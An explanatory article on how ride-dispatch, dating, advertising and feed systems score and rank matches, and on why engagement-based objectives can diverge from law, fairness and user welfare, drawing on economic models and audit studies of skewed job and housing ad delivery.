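# How matching and recommendation systems can ignore law, ethics and user welfare

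## How platforms decide which people and offers to bring together

A matching or recommendation system is software that selects which drivers, flats, job openings, dating profiles, advertisements or posts a user of an online service sees, and in what order. Many of these services are two-sided platforms, which bring together two groups who need each other, such as riders and drivers or employers and job seekers. A match is any pairing that the platform proposes or makes, either between two people or between a person and an offer, an advertisement or a post.

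A large platform has far more possible matches than anyone could look through, so its software computes a number for each one, called the match score, and uses it to rank or assign them. The score is based on a ranking objective, the quantity that the operator built the system to maximize, such as bookings, clicks, completed trips or revenue. These objectives mostly rest on engagement, the actions that a platform records. This causes much of the trouble, because a platform records a click or a payment within seconds but often has no record of whether the match was lawful or fair, or whether the people in it were still glad of it a month later.

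### From candidates to a ranked list

Ride dispatch illustrates the steps well because the software repeats all of them every few moments. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company DiDi dispatches rides in its markets abroad. At fixed intervals, the system gathers every open order and every free driver in the city as candidates. The social network X (formerly Twitter) gathers its candidates by combining posts from the accounts a user follows with posts that a machine-learning model finds elsewhere on the site, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

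Platforms next remove ineligible pairs. DiDi's software drops pairs that break its rules on pickup distance, service range and other business matters. *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026), which studied the Japanese dating service CoupLink from the inside, describes eligibility conditions on distance and age difference. A legal prohibition fits most naturally at this stage, because a pair removed here never receives a score.

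For each remaining pair, DiDi's models estimate how likely the driver is to answer the order, how likely the passenger is to cancel after that, and how likely the driver is to cancel. The models use 113 facts about the order, 140 about the driver and 32 about the pair. A formula that DiDi's staff wrote by hand then combines the three probabilities with factors such as pickup time and platform revenue into one number per pair.

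It is easy to take that combining step for more forecasting, but it is a decision about what matters. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) makes the point about X. One part of X's system predicts how likely a user is to reply to a post, repost it, like it and so on; another part multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. In the code that X published in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. Suppose one post has a 2% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like, while a second has 0.5% and 40%. On those two reactions alone the first post wins under the old weights, 0.32 to about 0.27. With the reply at 5.0 and the like still at 0.5, the second wins, 0.225 to 0.15. The user is the same and so are the predictions. Platforms adjust such weights often, as the Knight First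 Amendment Institute noted in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

Once the software has scores, it uses them to rank options or assign pairs. A feed only needs to sort items by score. A dispatch system has to consider the pairings together, because each driver can take only one order, and the best driver for one passenger may be the only driver for another. DiDi uses the Kuhn–Munkres algorithm, a standard method for finding the set of pairings with the highest total score.

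Finally, the system learns from what people do. DiDi logs who answered, who cancelled and which trips were completed, then uses these records to train its next models. CoupLink updates its models every day. DiDi has no such records for pairs it never offered to a driver, so its models learn directly only about matches that earlier versions of the system selected.

Liu and colleagues have since replaced the three middle stages (prediction, combination and assignment) with a single model. In two-week live tests in three cities, it raised the share of orders that ended in a completed trip by an average of 3.86% over the older pipeline, and the total value of trips by 2.97%. A measure of bad passenger experiences fell by 15.17%, so a change that improves the platform's own measures can also benefit passengers. But the matches the new model learns from as examples are completed trips, and these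 include any ride that frightened the passenger if neither side cancelled it.

### Stated preferences and predicted behaviour

An older method starts from what people say they want. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley set it out in 1962, in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*. Each applicant ranks the colleges and each college ranks the applicants. Every applicant first applies to their top choice. Each college provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to its number of places, and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. A college may drop an applicant it has kept if one it prefers applies later, which is why economists call the procedure deferred acceptance. It ends when no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply. The outcome is stable, meaning that no applicant and college would both rather have each other than what they ended up with.

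Nobody can rank every job opening in a country. *Optimizing Rankings for Recommendation in Matching Markets* (Su, Bayoumi and Joachims, 2022) gives this as the reason recommendation is a different task from stable matching. A stable-matching procedure starts with people's completed preferences and determines the matches. A job site helps people find out what they prefer by showing them a short list and letting them choose. It guesses what to include from the behaviour of each user and of similar people.

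An ordinary online shop only has to predict what the customer wants. Under standard assumptions, it serves each customer best by sorting products by the probability that the customer will want them. Su and colleagues show why this rule fails for jobs or dates, where the other side also has to agree and has limited time. If every candidate's list starts with the same famous employer, most of the applications to that employer go unread, a form of waste known as congestion.

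Engineers can also run Gale and Shapley's method, deferred acceptance, on values the platform computes. Liu and colleagues tried this with DiDi's pair values in simulations built from past orders, and drivers answered roughly 0.4 to 0.8% fewer orders than under Kuhn–Munkres. For dating platforms, Sekiya and colleagues proved that if the platform ranks both sides by one shared score, deferred acceptance gives the same result as going down the list of all pairs from the highest score and matching each pair in which both sides still have room. The matches are then stable only with respect to the platform's predictions, because no one in this market has stated a preference.

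### Three scores in use

CoupLink's score is the simplest. A "date", in the vocabulary of Sekiya and colleagues, is a mutual like that allows two users to exchange messages. For one to happen, the person who sees the recommendation (usually a man) must log in and send a like, and the person recommended must log in and return it. The score multiplies the four probabilities:

dating rate = sender's login rate × sender's like rate × receiver's login rate × receiver's return-like rate

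With invented values of 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the dating rate is 1.8%. Apart from minor adjustments, CoupLink shows each user the people with whom this rate is highest.

The predictions behind it are good. Given one recommendation that led to a like and one that did not, the like model ranks the first higher about 91% of the time. The weakest of the four models, which predicts returned likes, is right 80% of the time in the equivalent comparison. The choice of formula matters even when the predictions stay the same. In a simulation with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, sorting by the chance of a like alone produced 4.18 likes and 0.22 dates per man per day, while sorting by the full product produced 3.53 likes and 0.35 dates. These figures count only events that the platform can see, so they don't show whether any of these people met or wanted to meet again.

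Money enters with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Each time a space for an advertisement comes up on a user's screen, Meta holds an auction among the advertisements aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

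The estimated action rate is the probability that the user will do what the advertiser is paying for, such as clicking. The quality score is Meta's estimate of how good the ad's content is. Suppose one advertiser bids $10 for a click and the user has a 2% chance of clicking its ad, while a rival bids $4 and the user has a 6% chance of clicking the rival's ad. If both ads have a quality score of 0.05, the totals are 0.25 and 0.29, and the lower bidder wins.

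Meta engineers Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) write the sum a little differently in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*. They add a "quality bid", which reflects the user's experience, to an advertiser bid that already represents the money value of showing the ad once. The two versions seem compatible to me only in that multiplying a price per click by the chance of a click gives a price per showing.

 

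Meta's *Bidding overview* for software developers calls the same calculation an "effective bid". Most advertisers set only a budget, and Meta's software chooses a bid for each user. These advertisers don't see the bids or the action rates. An employer who asks for applicants of any kind can therefore get an audience shaped by Meta's estimates without knowing what those estimates were.

The simplest form of ride dispatch needs little prediction. Uber originally matched each rider immediately with the closest free driver. According to Uber's *Matching riders with drivers*, the company now waits a few seconds, groups nearby riders and drivers into a batch, and looks for the pairing that keeps the average wait short. In Uber's example, two riders wait 2 and 9 minutes under the old rule. Under the new one, each waits 4 minutes, which cuts the total wait from 11 minutes to 8 but makes the first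 rider wait longer. Location matters most, adjusted for traffic and street layout, and the software also considers which drivers are available in the area, the type of vehicle and airport queues. Uber computes a safety score but does not list it among these factors.

Sending each rider the nearest free driver can leave a whole ride-hailing system stuck with long pickups, as *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (2025) shows, even though the rule looks sensible for a single trip. When free drivers are scarce, the nearest may be far away, and a driver on the way to a distant pickup is unavailable to the next rider. A maximum pickup distance helps only if the operator chooses it carefully. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) describes other dispatch systems that scored each driver-rider pair by price instead of distance. The early versions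 ignored where the trip would leave the driver.

### What a score can leave out

None of the three formulas has a term for whether a transaction is legal. That depends on facts such as whether the driver has a licence, whether the handbag is counterfeit, or whether the landlord may let the flat. The answer is usually yes or no, and a high probability of acceptance has no bearing on it, since counterfeits may well sell better than genuine goods.

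Ethics covers unfair treatment and third-party harm. A system treats people unfairly if, for instance, it shows a well-paid job mostly to men when women are just as qualified. Third-party harm falls on someone who is not part of the match. A host and a group of guests may both be delighted with a weekend let that keeps the neighbours awake for two nights. The platform receives a fee and two good reviews, but the neighbours can't leave a review because they have no account.

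Welfare here means how well off people are by their own considered judgement, rather than by what they click. Researchers in this field often use the word more narrowly. Su and colleagues define social welfare as the expected number of successful matches, and Sekiya and colleagues call the average number of dates a "fundamental welfare measure". Counting matches is a reasonable start where a match is hard to get and rarely regretted. People who apply for a job generally want one, for example, and someone who pays for a ride home probably prefers it to walking. Counting works less well for mutual likes, which take almost no effort and which Sekiya and colleagues treat as an intermediate outcome. It works worst where one side has a reason to deceive. A swindler who writes charming messages and logs in every evening could score very well on all four of CoupLink's rates.

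Real platforms' scores do account for some of these concerns. DiDi's predicted cancellations are a rough sign of dissatisfaction, and so is the chance that a user of X will mark a post as unwanted, which had a high weight in the 2023 formula. Meta includes a quality score for the user's benefit. A platform may also handle the law entirely in the removal step, so its score doesn't need a legal term. Leaving a problem out of the score causes harm when the removal step doesn't cover it either.

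### Constraints and penalties

An operator has two basic tools for making the system account for one of these matters. A constraint rules out a match whatever its score. A penalty lowers a match's score for a risk or harm, but a strong enough match can outweigh it.

Meta uses something like both constraints and penalties for advertisements about housing, jobs and credit. It applies constraints by refusing to run these advertisements unless the advertiser has labelled them as such, and by barring advertisers from selecting the audience for a job advertisement by gender. Once a labelled advertisement is running, Meta's software compares the people who see it with the people the advertiser made eligible, and multiplies the bid up or down to make the two groups more alike. Like a penalty, the multiplier changes the advertisement's score, and therefore its odds of winning an auction, without forbidding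 anything.

In this example with invented numbers, a platform can show a user one of three offers. It earns a fee if the user accepts, and it scores each offer by multiplying the chance of acceptance by the fee.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Fee | Score | Expected harm per match | Value after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 5 | 1.00 | 6 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
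| C | 0.05 | 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

A ranks first on the score alone. But suppose each match with A causes an expected harm of 6, in the same units as the fee, to the user or somebody else. A's value becomes 0.20 × (5 − 6) = −0.20, and it falls to last place. Over a thousand showings, A would bring in 1,000 in fees and cause 1,200 in harm, but the platform's accounts would include only the fees.

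A can lose its place even if it is not harmful on balance. It drops behind B once the harm per match passes 1 and behind C once it passes 2.5, but its fee exceeds the harm until the harm reaches 5.

If the law forbids A, a penalty is the wrong tool because a high enough fee can outweigh it. If the fee for A rises to 50, its value after the same penalty is 0.20 × (50 − 6) = 8.80, far above the others. A constraint would keep A off the list at any fee. For harms that vary in degree, however, a constraint is often too strict, since almost every ride carries some risk and a rule against all risk would end the service. A penalty allows for degrees of harm, but its usefulness depends on how accurately the harm is estimated, and the platform usually makes that estimate itself. If it estimates the harm from A at 0.5 instead of 6, A scores 0.90 and stays at the top.

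## What economic models say about matches and welfare

In the example of offers A, B and C, the platform could correct its ranking because it knew how much harm each match caused. Real platforms must infer benefit and harm mostly from what users do. Economic models give four reasons why a system can increase matches or time spent and still leave people worse off than another ranking would. People sometimes choose what they don't want. One person's match can take away someone else's chance to match. A platform may earn more while people search than when they succeed. Some of the harm falls on people who aren't part of the match.

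### Choices that people would rather not make

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that platforms can misjudge what users want when they infer it from what users consume. A platform is in the position of a party host whose guest eats a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. The paper models a social media feed to work out the consequences.

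In the model, a user decides either on impulse or by deliberation. On impulse, the user moves from an appealing item to the next without considering whether to stop. When an item lacks that appeal, the user weighs the value of staying against other uses of the time. The user also deliberates about whether to open the app at all. The model defines the user's welfare by these deliberate judgements alone.

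An item is worth v on average while the user is still interested, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the user's interest survives with probability q. Each item triggers the impulse to continue with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". While interest lasts, for 1/(1 − q) items on average, the user gains v − W per item. After that the user wants to leave but stays until an item fails to trigger the impulse. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs the user W. Adding up:

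session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Impulse therefore lengthens the session and lowers its value. Here are three feeds with invented numbers and W = 1:

| Feed | v | q | p | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interest lasts longer | 1.5 | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |

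Both changes lengthen the session from 10 items to 14, but one makes the user better off and the other eliminates four fifths of the benefit. A platform that observes only session length can't tell which change it has made.

If the platform keeps raising moreishness, sessions reach 15 items at p = 5/6, where the user gains nothing. Slightly beyond that point, the user stops opening the app and engagement drops abruptly to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting with the longest sessions gives the user zero net value. The platform's data would show engagement climbing steadily until the user quit.

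Moreishness isn't always bad, because moreish items are often better. Suppose an item's value rises with moreishness, from 1.5 when p is 0 towards 2 as p approaches 1. The user is best off when p is about 0.55, where a session lasts 11 items and is worth 6.5 to the user. But sessions keep getting longer until p is about 0.90, when they last more than 19 items and are worth nothing.

The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy. It goes wrong because it observes how long people stay but not what they gain, and because people stay partly on impulse. A browser plugin that re-sorted the feed for the user's benefit would make the same mistake with the same data. Without impulse (p = 0), session length is a much better guide to what users gain, though still an imperfect one. For example, a feed with v = 1.2 and q = 0.95 holds people for 20 items, twice as long as the starting feed,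 but is worth 4 to them instead of 5.

Behaviour can mislead even when nobody acts on impulse. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) models a job seeker who sees vacancies one at a time and applies whenever the expected gain outweighs the effort of applying and the disappointment of a possible rejection. An application shows that the expected gain was large enough, but not by how much, or how likely the employer is to accept the applicant. The difference between predicting what people do and working out what they want is known as the inversion problem.

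Under the model's assumptions about how tastes vary, the best score for a vacancy is, up to a scaling factor:

welfare score = chance of hire after applying × −ln(1 − chance of applying)

The logarithm stands in for the size of the gain. If a seeker is almost certain to apply for a job, the job must be well above the bar. Three invented vacancies show how far the possible rankings can disagree:

| Job | Chance of applying | Chance of hire after applying | Chance of both | Welfare score |
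|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.051 |
| Z | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.036 | 0.092 |

Sorting by applications puts job X first and sorting by hires puts job Y first, but job Z is best for the seeker because a hire there is only slightly less likely than at Y and worth about twice as much. The argument relies on seekers knowing their chances of success and judging the jobs correctly, so it describes a best case for inferring preferences from behaviour.

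Bied and colleagues tested the idea with France's public employment service. The service had a system that matched vacancies to job seekers' stated criteria, and the researchers had built another that predicted hires. On average, the vacancy with the best hiring prediction ranked 2,027th by stated criteria. In a first experiment, a ranking that weighted the two systems equally drew about 15% more clicks than stated criteria alone. In a second, with 30,973 job seekers, a hiring model that also took in preferences and predicted applications drew about twice as many applications as stated criteria did. It came close to the best possible ranking by the model's own measure of welfare.

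However, ranking by predicted applications alone did nearly as well, and Bied and colleagues call the inversion problem modest in this setting. It is modest because people applied to fewer than 1% of the vacancies they saw. At such low rates, the welfare score is almost the same as the chance of being hired, and the disagreements in the table above disappear. The problem could be much larger on a service whose recommendations people usually follow. Hires were also too rare, at 0.42 per thousand recommendations in the comparison group, to check the welfare measure against real outcomes.

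### Matches that use up other people's chances

Bied and colleagues compute each seeker's list as if nobody else were looking for work, and they acknowledge that this could send many people to the same vacancy. A small example shows how such congestion can reduce hiring. Ten people are looking for work, and there are two jobs, A and B. The platform can show each seeker one job. A seeker applies with probability 0.6 if shown A and 0.5 if shown B. Each employer hires one person if anyone applies.

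Each seeker is more likely to apply if the platform recommends A rather than B. If the platform sends all ten seekers to A, it gets 6 applications on average. The chance that nobody applies is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in ten thousand, so A almost certainly makes one hire and B makes none. If the platform sends five seekers to each job, average applications fall by 8%, to 5.5. A now hires with probability 1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.99 and B with probability 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97, so the average number of hires almost doubles, to 1.96. Applicants also waste less effort, since 36% of applications succeed instead of 17%.

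The tenth seeker sent to A adds 0.6 of an application but less than 0.0002 of a hire, because someone else has almost certainly applied already. The first seeker sent to B adds half a hire. This depends on each job having a single place. If both employers would take everyone who applied, sending all ten seekers to A would produce 6 hires, compared with 5.5 from an even split, and counting applications would give the right answer.

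One remedy is to limit how often the platform recommends each vacancy, which means planning everybody's lists together. *Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners* (Abeliuk, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2019) summarizes another from the economists Yash Kanoria and Daniela Saban. When people on both sides of a market spend effort looking through candidates, preventing one side from searching can raise welfare.

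Today's matches also affect who is left tomorrow. Ikegami (2026), in *Exposure Design for Two-Sided Platforms*, models people who meet possible partners in turn and accept one only if the match is worth more than continuing to search. Ikegami defines user value as the total worth of continued search to everyone on both sides. A platform that rushes the best pairs together gets a large surplus from today's matches. The people who remain then meet partners who are less appealing and who find them less appealing. They may lower their standards in response, which can raise the number of matches for a while even as their prospects get worse.

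Maximizing today's surplus therefore doesn't in general maximize user value. A platform that maximizes today's surplus also shows people too few possible partners, under conditions that Ikegami considers mild in large markets. The result depends on people looking ahead and on the platform controlling whom they meet. If everyone visited once and accepted or rejected a single offer, today's matches could not harm anyone's later search.

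Ikegami applied the model to a Japanese service that matches doctors with short-term jobs, using data from a month in which 1,132 doctors and 2,446 jobs produced 1,358 contracts. The rule that maximized user value improved on the actual market for both sides, but most of the gain came from showing doctors more jobs. When each doctor saw only as many jobs as in the actual market, the rule did no better than that market. Doctors had found about 70% of the contacts through their own searches, so the pairs that met were already promising.

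### Platforms that profit from the search

A dating service that charges by the month or shows advertisements earns money from people who are still looking. *(Mis-)Matchmaker* (Gieselmann, 2025) models which matches such a service would propose if it had no competitors and knew how desirable each user was. In each period, users meet one person and either pay a fee or see advertisements. Each partner's benefit from a match is the product of the two people's desirability, so total welfare is highest when the service immediately introduces people to equally desirable partners.

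In Gieselmann's example, high types have desirability 2 and low types have desirability 1. Two high types get 4 each from a match, a mixed pair gets 2 each, and two low types get 1 each. Suppose the service charges everyone 0.5 per period, one high type joins for every three low types, and hardly anyone drops out. If the service immediately introduces people of the same type to each other, everyone pays 0.5 and leaves. High types end up 3.5 better off and low types 0.5 better off.

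Gieselmann's formulas give a more profitable plan. The service introduces high types to each other only a quarter of the time, and low types to each other half the time. High types reject the low types they meet, so they search for four periods on average and pay 2. Low types search for two periods on average and pay 1. For every four people who join, the service collects 5 instead of 2. Everyone still leaves with a partner of their own type, but the high types' net gain falls to 2 and the low types' to nothing. The service can't make the search any longer at this fee, because high types would start to accept low types and low types would stop joining. With other proportions of high and low types, the most profitable plan also produces some mixed couples, so users suffer bad matches as well as delay.

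The service needs user data for this plan because it must distinguish the types to decide whom to keep apart. The plan is attractive to the service because its fees are limited. If it could charge each type any price, it would charge high types 4 and low types 1, introduce everyone to the right partner in the first period and collect 7 per four people. The matching would be perfect, but users would pay their entire gain in fees.

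Gieselmann offers several reasons why services don't work that way. Apple caps a single in-app purchase at $999.99, and many people are reluctant to pay large sums online. Well-targeted advertising can earn more than fees. People who overrate their own desirability underestimate how many months they will be paying for. Gieselmann describes what would be profitable under the stated assumptions but includes no data on whether any dating service does it.

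Abeliuk and colleagues put a limit on such losses. In their model, a dating site maximizes the number of people who come back. People don't return after a terrible match, because they have given up on the site, or after a perfect one, because they no longer need it. If match quality runs from 0 to 1 and the chance of returning is quality × (1 − quality), the most people return when everyone has a match of quality 0.5.

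The "price of anarchy" is the worst-case total welfare of users on this site, as a share of the best possible total. Abeliuk and colleagues prove that for this return function it is at least 0.18, however many users the site has. This is a rather weak guarantee, because it rules out only a loss of more than 82% and is not an estimate of the actual loss.

They also ran an experiment in which slot machines stood in for dates. In each of ten rounds, a player could keep the current machine, ask for a new one, or leave and collect 6 cents for every round not played. One algorithm assigned machines to maximize players' winnings, and another to maximize requests for a new machine. The request-maximizing algorithm got at least 50% more requests, but its players won less than they would have with random assignment. Where good machines were rarest, its players earned on average exactly what they would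 have earned by leaving at the start. The algorithm had no information about the payment for leaving, but it had learned from players' choices how little they could win and still ask for another machine.

In theory, competition removes the loss. Abeliuk and colleagues add rival sites to their model and assume that a user who wants to date again is more likely to return to the same site if the last match there was good. The harder it is to win back a user who has left, the closer the site's best policy comes to giving each user the best match it can. The slot-machine experiment did not test this, because players could not switch to a rival algorithm. Its "competitive" market was one where good machines were scarce.

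### Harm to people outside the match

A platform would still recommend a weekend let that keeps the neighbours awake even if its users chose wisely, it planned for scarce partners, and it earned money only from matches that both sides were glad of. If the guests value the weekend at $500, providing it costs the host $200, and the price is $350, each side gains $150 and both accept. But if the neighbours would together have paid $400 for two quiet nights, the let leaves the guests, host and neighbours $100 worse off in total.

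Suppose two flats have the same price and appeal equally to guests, but one has much thinner walls, so its guests' noise disturbs the neighbours. Guests and hosts accept both lets equally often, write the same reviews and come back at the same rate. A platform could not distinguish the harmful let from the harmless one using data about guests' and hosts' behaviour, however much it collected. If it increases successful matches for lets like the thin-walled flat, it increases the harm to neighbours proportionally.

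Economists call a harm of this kind an externality. Congestion is also an externality, but it falls on other users, so the platform has some record of it in unanswered applications. The neighbours take no action that the platform records, and nobody in the match has to compensate them. An operator can change this by accepting complaints from people without an account, and a law can change it by making the host pay. The models in this section are little help in estimating the size of such harms, because none includes anyone outside the platform. Bied and colleagues also leave out the employers' side of the market.

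### AI buyers and the quality of offers

People get tired of comparing options and act on impulse. Software that shops for them might not, and then acceptance would be a better sign of quality. *Magentic Marketplace*, by Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), tests this idea in a simulated market. Each AI buyer received a customer's request, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music, and had to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price. AI sellers answered the buyer's questions and made offers. The researchers measured customer welfare as the value of a fulfilled request minus the price, and an order that missed any requirement had no value.

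When each buyer received the three best-fitting businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. With an ordinary text search, the commercial models did less well but still beat a rule of picking the cheapest restaurant that served the right dishes.

The models made worse choices when the search returned more businesses. With 100 results instead of 3, customer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. All of them also strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a good offer. Match scores trained on these acceptances would mostly reflect how quickly sellers reply. These results were published in October 2025, and newer models may compare offers more carefully.

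AI buyers can cause congestion as well. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares AI agents with the human subjects of a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in which sellers knew more than buyers. The AI buyers concentrated on fewer sellers than the human buyers did. A central allocation can help where goods are scarce. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a test by Aldridge in which simulated shopping agents competed for ten headphone products, one unit of each. Under random assignment, 50.3% of agents did worse than their fallback. An allocation based on the agents' reported preferences cut that share to 15.6%. But an agent could gain by misreporting what its user wanted, so the method needs a way to reward honesty.

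Such results can depend heavily on how researchers build the simulation. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) re-examined a simulated market in which protective rules appeared to raise welfare, and found that much of the effect came from the software set-up around the AI agents. Changing the sellers' incentives also did not consistently raise or lower their profits, which casts doubt on whether the sellers were pursuing profit at all.

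### When acceptance tracks welfare

There is a good case that objectives based on acceptance stay close to welfare in many markets, because people can refuse a bad match, abandon a service that wastes their time, or switch to a rival. The models above support part of this argument and show its limits.

Users' freedom to leave limits how far a platform can lower their welfare. In the models of Kleinberg and colleagues and of Gieselmann, people join only if they expect to be at least as well off as they would be without the platform, so it can make them worse off only if they misjudge their prospects. They can still be much worse off than they would be with a better ranking. The most tempting feed that people will still open leaves its users exactly as well off as they would be without it, and so does the dating service that prolongs the low types' search.

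Acceptance is most informative about users' welfare when it takes thought and both sides have to agree. Predicted hires were a good guide to welfare in the French experiments, and hires are among the most deliberate kinds of match. Experiments on live services have also measured gains to users from personalized ranking. A swipe or another minute of viewing takes much less thought, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, engagement tracks welfare reliably only if the platform improves the content without making it harder to stop consuming.

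A platform's interests align with its users' when a successful match brings them back. A doctor who finds a good weekend shift will probably want another next month. The Japanese service in Ikegami's study charges doctors nothing and earns its money from the hospitals and clinics that list jobs, so it needs doctors to return. Rides and holiday lets work similarly. But a dating service can lose two customers when it makes a successful match, and a person who finds a permanent job stops looking for work for years.

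Competition helps if users can recognize a better service and switch to it easily. Doctors and clinics in Japan, for example, commonly use several platforms at a time. Competition is less likely to help in dating. As Gieselmann notes, Match Group owns Tinder, Hinge, OkCupid and several other large services, and recent research found that users treat even Tinder and Bumble as nearly independent products rather than substitutes. For people outside the match, such as neighbours, competition may offer no protection. If one service refuses noisy weekend lets, the host can list the flat on another, and guests will book it there.

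## Experiments with paid test ads for jobs and housing

Being able to turn down a bad job or a poor flat gives people some protection from a platform that ranks by acceptance, but it does not help with offers they never see. US law prohibits discrimination in advertising for jobs, housing and credit. To find out whether platforms' software keeps such offers from some groups, researchers buy ads and look at who receives them. This is a form of audit, which tests a system from outside using only what an ordinary user or advertiser can do.

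The researchers look for skewed delivery, which means that an ad reaches one group far more than another even though the advertiser targeted both in the same way. They measure delivery by impressions, the number of times the platform shows an ad, or by reach, the number of different people who see it. An ad shown five times to each of 100 people has 500 impressions and a reach of 100.

Advertisers can also exclude people on purpose. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica bought housing ads on Facebook that excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities". Facebook later stopped advertisers from choosing the audience for housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or postcode. The experiments in this section test what the platform's own software does when the advertiser excludes nobody.

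### Changing one thing at a time

The basic method is to run two or more ads at the same time, with the same target audience, budget and bidding instructions, and to change one thing between them. If the ads reach different mixes of people, that change is the likely reason. The ads run at the same time because the mix of people online and the bids of other advertisers change over the day.

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) established the method in *Discrimination through optimization*, spending more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. The US housing department had recently accused Facebook of enabling discrimination, and Facebook had replied that the department had "no evidence" that the company's ad delivery software played a part.

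In one experiment, the ads differed only in their daily budget, which ranged from $1 to $50. The ads with the smallest budgets reached audiences that were more than 55% male. With high budgets, the share of men fell below 45%.

Competition between advertisers explains why an ad with a small budget may be shown mostly to men. Suppose rivals will pay 0.8 cents to show an ad to a man and 1.2 cents to show it to a woman. An advertiser that bids 1 cent will reach only men, even if it values both equally. If a bigger budget lets the software bid 1.3 cents, the ad can reach women too. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker had already suggested this explanation when their ads for careers in science and technology went mostly to men, although women were more likely to click on them.

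An ad's content affected the gender mix of its audience much more than its budget did. With identical settings, an ad about bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% male, and one about cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90% female. When Ali and colleagues removed the text and pictures, leaving only a link to a relevant website, most of the difference disappeared. The bodybuilding ad's audience was then 48% male and the cosmetics ad's was 40% male. Restoring the text changed little, but restoring the picture brought back the full skew.

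Two further tests make it unlikely that Facebook's software learned this from which ad early male and female viewers clicked on. In the first, Ali and colleagues swapped the two pictures after the ads had run for six and a half hours. Within an hour the gender balance of the audiences had reversed, although how often men and women clicked had not changed significantly.

In the second experiment, the researchers took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent. People saw a white square, but the file still contained the whole picture. When the ads were targeted at all US users, about 60% of the people shown the invisible "male" pictures were men, compared with about 45% for the invisible "female" pictures. The gender balance was statistically indistinguishable from that of the same ads with visible pictures. Viewers can't respond to a picture they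 can't see, so the software had almost certainly analysed the image and predicted who would be interested.

### Test ads for real jobs and homes

Ali and colleagues next advertised eleven kinds of job, linking each ad to real listings. For each job they ran five versions of the ad, with pictures of a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, or a scene without people. The audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. For janitor jobs, it was more than 65% female and more than 75% Black.

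The main remaining explanation for these differences is the platform's prediction of who would find each ad relevant. If competition from other advertisers had made women more expensive to reach, every ad should have leaned towards men to a similar degree, because all the ads ran at the same time, with the same budget, and competed with the same advertisers for the same people. Instead, some ads went overwhelmingly to men and others to women.

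The evidence on race needs more care because Facebook doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad. Ali and colleagues inferred it using public voter records from North Carolina, which list race. They uploaded lists of only white voters from one set of regions, including Raleigh, and only Black voters from another, including Charlotte. When Facebook reported that someone in Raleigh had seen an ad, the researchers counted that person as white. About a tenth of the audience saw the ads outside these regions, so the researchers could not classify them.

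Each housing ad ran twice, with the regions reversed the second time, so that a local preference for cheap houses would not look like a racial difference. The share of Black users in the audience ranged from 51% for some housing ads to over 72% for others. The job ads had no such reversal, so their racial figures may partly reflect differences between places such as Raleigh and Charlotte. The gender figures don't have this problem, because Facebook reports gender directly from what users enter in their profiles.

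Ali and colleagues say that they measured only their own ads and can't tell how job or housing ads are delivered in general. An advertiser also can't see who applied for a job or got one. Someone who missed a test ad may have found the same listing elsewhere.

### Relevance and qualifications

Showing people relevant ads is often harmless and useful. When Ali and colleagues advertised lists of the year's best albums, the audience was 80% white for country music, 13% for hip-hop and 45% for a general list. Few people would call these differences unjust. For jobs, a platform could argue that the software is finding the best-qualified people, and US law lets employers prefer candidates with qualifications that a job genuinely requires.

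Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested whether job ads reach different proportions of men and women even when the jobs require similar qualifications. They advertised pairs of real jobs with similar requirements but different proportions of men and women in the workforce. One pair of ads sought delivery drivers for the pizza chain Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and the grocery service Instacart, whose drivers are mostly women. A system that looked only for qualified people should send both ads to about the same mix of men and women.

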